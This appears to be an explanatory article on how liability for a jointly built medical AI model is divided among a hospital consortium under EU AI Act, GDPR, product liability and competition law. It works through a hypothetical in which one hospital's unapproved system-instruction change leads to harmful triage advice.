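An agreement on prices doesn't become legal because its members say it protects safety. American engineers once banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful.

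A properly conducted vote is not a complete defence either. In the 1980s makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited people to join a fire safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its code. They won by 394 to 390. A plastic conduit maker sued one of the steel companies, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the company had no immunity from competition law.

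The hospitals' dispute over the emergency threshold is mostly medical, but Ash and Birch also have business reasons for their positions. Ash can decide alone that its website will send fewer people to its crowded department. If it persuades the other three to do the same, the hospitals should be able to justify the threshold on medical grounds. Birch should be equally careful about a rule that sends the other hospitals' doubtful cases to its clinics. Similarly, AI developers can more easily defend an agreement to release no model until it passes a safety test than an agreement to release nothing before June.

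### Who counts as the provider

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the provider, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* defines as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how this applies to consortia. The provider is typically the coordinator but can be the consortium itself, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Which one it is depends on the facts and the contracts, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) notes. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

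Charles University, which coordinates OpenEuroLLM, could therefore be the provider of a model that 20 partners built. The guidelines generally treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. That is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset, and OpenEuroLLM's first model has nine billion parameters. An open licence would exempt the university from some paperwork, but it would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. ALT-EDIC is a legal person, so it could more easily be the provider itself. Its members' liability is limited to their contributions.

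A coordinator can't describe data it has never seen, so the members' agreement should require each member to document its data and should let the coordinator refuse undocumented contributions.

A member that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the limit would be 10²⁴. A member that becomes a provider would normally have to document only its changes and the new training data. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the member also takes on all the safety duties for such models.

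The amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a member has changed a model's behaviour. A member could change what a model refuses, or when it sends patients to hospital, by training it on feedback with far less than a third of the original computing. For InstructGPT, this kind of training took under 2 percent.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover finished products as well as the models inside them, may apply to more of these changes. High-risk uses include emergency patient triage. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system in a way the original assessment did not foresee becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. Dale could become a provider by lowering its own threshold, unless the hospitals had assessed a range of thresholds in advance.

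These rules will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

### Joint control of patients' data

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, can make several members responsible at once. Organizations that together decide why and how to use personal data are joint controllers. Article 26 requires them to agree on who does what, such as who informs patients and who answers their requests, and to make the essence of the agreement available to patients. Whatever they agree, a patient can exercise her rights against any of them.

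Federated learning doesn't remove this responsibility, even though each hospital keeps its own records. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertising association that had written rules for recording people's consent to targeted ads could be a joint controller with its members, even if it had no direct access to the data. Hospitals that vote on which records to use in training, and for what purpose, are in a similar position. But joint control covers only what they decide together, so Birch isn't responsible for how Ash keeps its ordinary files.

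Under Article 82, anyone harmed by a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation. If several controllers took part in the same processing and are responsible for the damage, each is liable for all of it. A controller avoids liability only by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. A controller that has paid in full can recover the other controllers' shares from them.

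### When one member voted no

Suppose the four hospitals are in an EU country, and Ash coordinates the consortium and runs the server. Ash, Birch and Cedar vote to raise the threshold for recommending emergency care. Dale votes no but keeps the model on its website. A week later, without asking the other hospitals, someone at Ash adds a line to the system instructions telling the model to keep emergency referrals to a minimum. The next month, a patient on Dale's website describes tightness in her chest, and the model advises her to see a doctor in the morning. She has a heart attack overnight, can no longer work and suffers a loss of €200,000.

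| Law | Who might have to answer | Does Dale's no vote help it? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical negligence | Dale first, perhaps the others | It may hurt |
| Product liability | Whoever made the model or sold it under its own name | No |
| Data protection | Each hospital responsible for a breach | Mainly when the hospitals divide the bill |
| AI Act | The provider, probably Ash, and Dale for how it used the system | Not by itself |
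| Competition law | Members of an illegal agreement | Yes, if Dale objects openly and doesn't go along |

The patient would probably sue Dale, the one hospital that voted against the change, because its website gave her the advice. The minutes might help her case, since they show that Dale considered the threshold dangerous but still offered the model to patients. To win against the other three hospitals, she would have to show that they owed her a duty of care even though she had never dealt with them.

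New EU rules on product liability might make her claim easier. They treat software as a product and cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. She would have to prove that the model was defective and caused her injury, but not that anyone had been careless. The rules only apply to products supplied commercially, however, and public hospitals might argue that they don't supply the model that way.

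The GDPR would probably not help her here, because bad medical advice does not in itself breach data protection law. It would help if the model had given the advice because the hospitals had mixed up her record with someone else's. Each hospital responsible for the error would then owe her the full €200,000.

If Dale paid the full €200,000 and a court put 50 percent of the responsibility on Ash, 20 percent each on Birch and Cedar, and 10 percent on Dale, Dale could recover €100,000 from Ash and €40,000 each from Birch and Cedar. Dale would bear the remaining €20,000. If Cedar had gone bankrupt, Dale might have to bear Cedar's €40,000 as well.

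The AI Act would not compensate the patient. Once the high-risk rules apply, a regulator could fine Ash for failing in its duties as provider, and Dale if it had ignored its duties as a user, such as human oversight. Under the GDPR, a regulator could fine each hospital up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for its own breach. Some countries exempt public bodies from these fines.

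Competition law would probably not apply to a vote on medical advice. If the vote had been about fees, an open objection could have protected Dale. In 2016 the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian booking system whose operator had announced a cap on travel agencies' online discounts. It held that a judge may presume that agencies which knew about the cap had joined an illegal agreement, unless they had openly objected, reported it or otherwise shown that they had not gone along.

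### What a contract can and can't shift

A contract between the hospitals can settle who finally bears the cost, but it can't take away the patient's claim. The hospitals can agree what percentage each pays, require insurance and make Ash reimburse the others for changes it makes without approval. The AI Act also lets them reassign some duties. A hospital that puts its own name on an existing high-risk system normally becomes its provider, but the hospitals can agree that another of them will carry out the provider's duties.

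The hospitals can't exclude a patient's rights under the GDPR or the product liability rules. If Dale helped decide how to use the data, they can't declare that it isn't a controller. They also can't make an agreement on fees lawful by calling it a safety policy. Under American competition law, a company that loses at trial can owe three times the victims' losses. If it pays for everyone, federal law gives it no right to recover the others' shares, but members can agree beforehand how to split the bill.

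A clause that frees dissenters from paying, which Dale might ask for, would reward members for voting against everything and then using the model anyway. A fairer clause would protect a member that had asked to keep the previous version and been refused. The agreement could also give dissenters a right to keep that version for a few months, so that Dale could act on its objection.

### The American Medical Association's answer

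In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a brief that similarly divides responsibility for preventing harm among doctors, AI developers and the organizations that deploy clinical AI. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's view that doctors can't be the last safeguard against mistakes by tools whose development and use they mostly don't control. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the brief also criticizes contracts that require customers to cover a vendor's losses. The indemnity that Epic requires from Cosmos members is a clause of this general kind.

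The AMA's brief is not law, and the AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in moving liability away from them. Two weeks later, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that doctors were seeking legal protection. But the AMA's argument about control is sound, because a doctor at Dale who never saw the patient's conversation could not have corrected it.

Others have taken the opposite view. In an earlier Law360 report, the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld objected to principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards that, by his account, would make the doctor solely liable. He wanted liability to be shared, taking into account who is best placed to reduce the harm. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly.

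In a consortium, the hospitals are both developers and deployers, so the AMA's categories don't fully divide responsibility. Ehrenfeld's test works better because the hospitals can apply it to each decision. The three hospitals in the majority were best placed to prevent a bad threshold, Ash to prevent the unapproved line, and Dale to take the model off its website.

### Records that show who decided

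When many people contribute to a decision, each may assume that someone else is responsible for the result. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested a simple version of this in 1968. Students heard what sounded like another student having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended. Of those who thought four others were listening, 31 percent did. If five people each have a 31 percent chance of acting, independently of one another, the chance that at least one does is

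1 − 0.69⁵ = 84 percent

The extra listeners would therefore add nothing. Hospital staff have professional duties that the students did not have, but four hospitals might still report a dangerous answer no sooner than one would.

The consortium should name one person who has to act on each warning, with a deadline, and it should also record:

- the exact text of every proposal, the evidence members saw, how each voted and why any of them dissented;
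- every version of the model and its system instructions, with the names of those who changed and approved it;
- which version answered each patient, and when.

In the example, these records would show the line that Ash added. The hospitals could then run the patient's question through the model 100 times with the line and 100 times without it. If the answer was to wait 70 times with the line and 10 times without it, Ash would have a hard time blaming the vote. The logs would contain sensitive health data, so the hospitals would need strict limits on who can read them and how long they are kept.

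Candid records can also help the other side in court. The Justice Department quoted RealPage and landlords talking about a rising tide raising all ships, as evidence that they knew the software would align prices. Lawyers may therefore advise the hospitals to write down as little as possible. If the hospitals follow that advice, Dale may be unable to prove that it objected, and Birch and Cedar that they never approved Ash's line.
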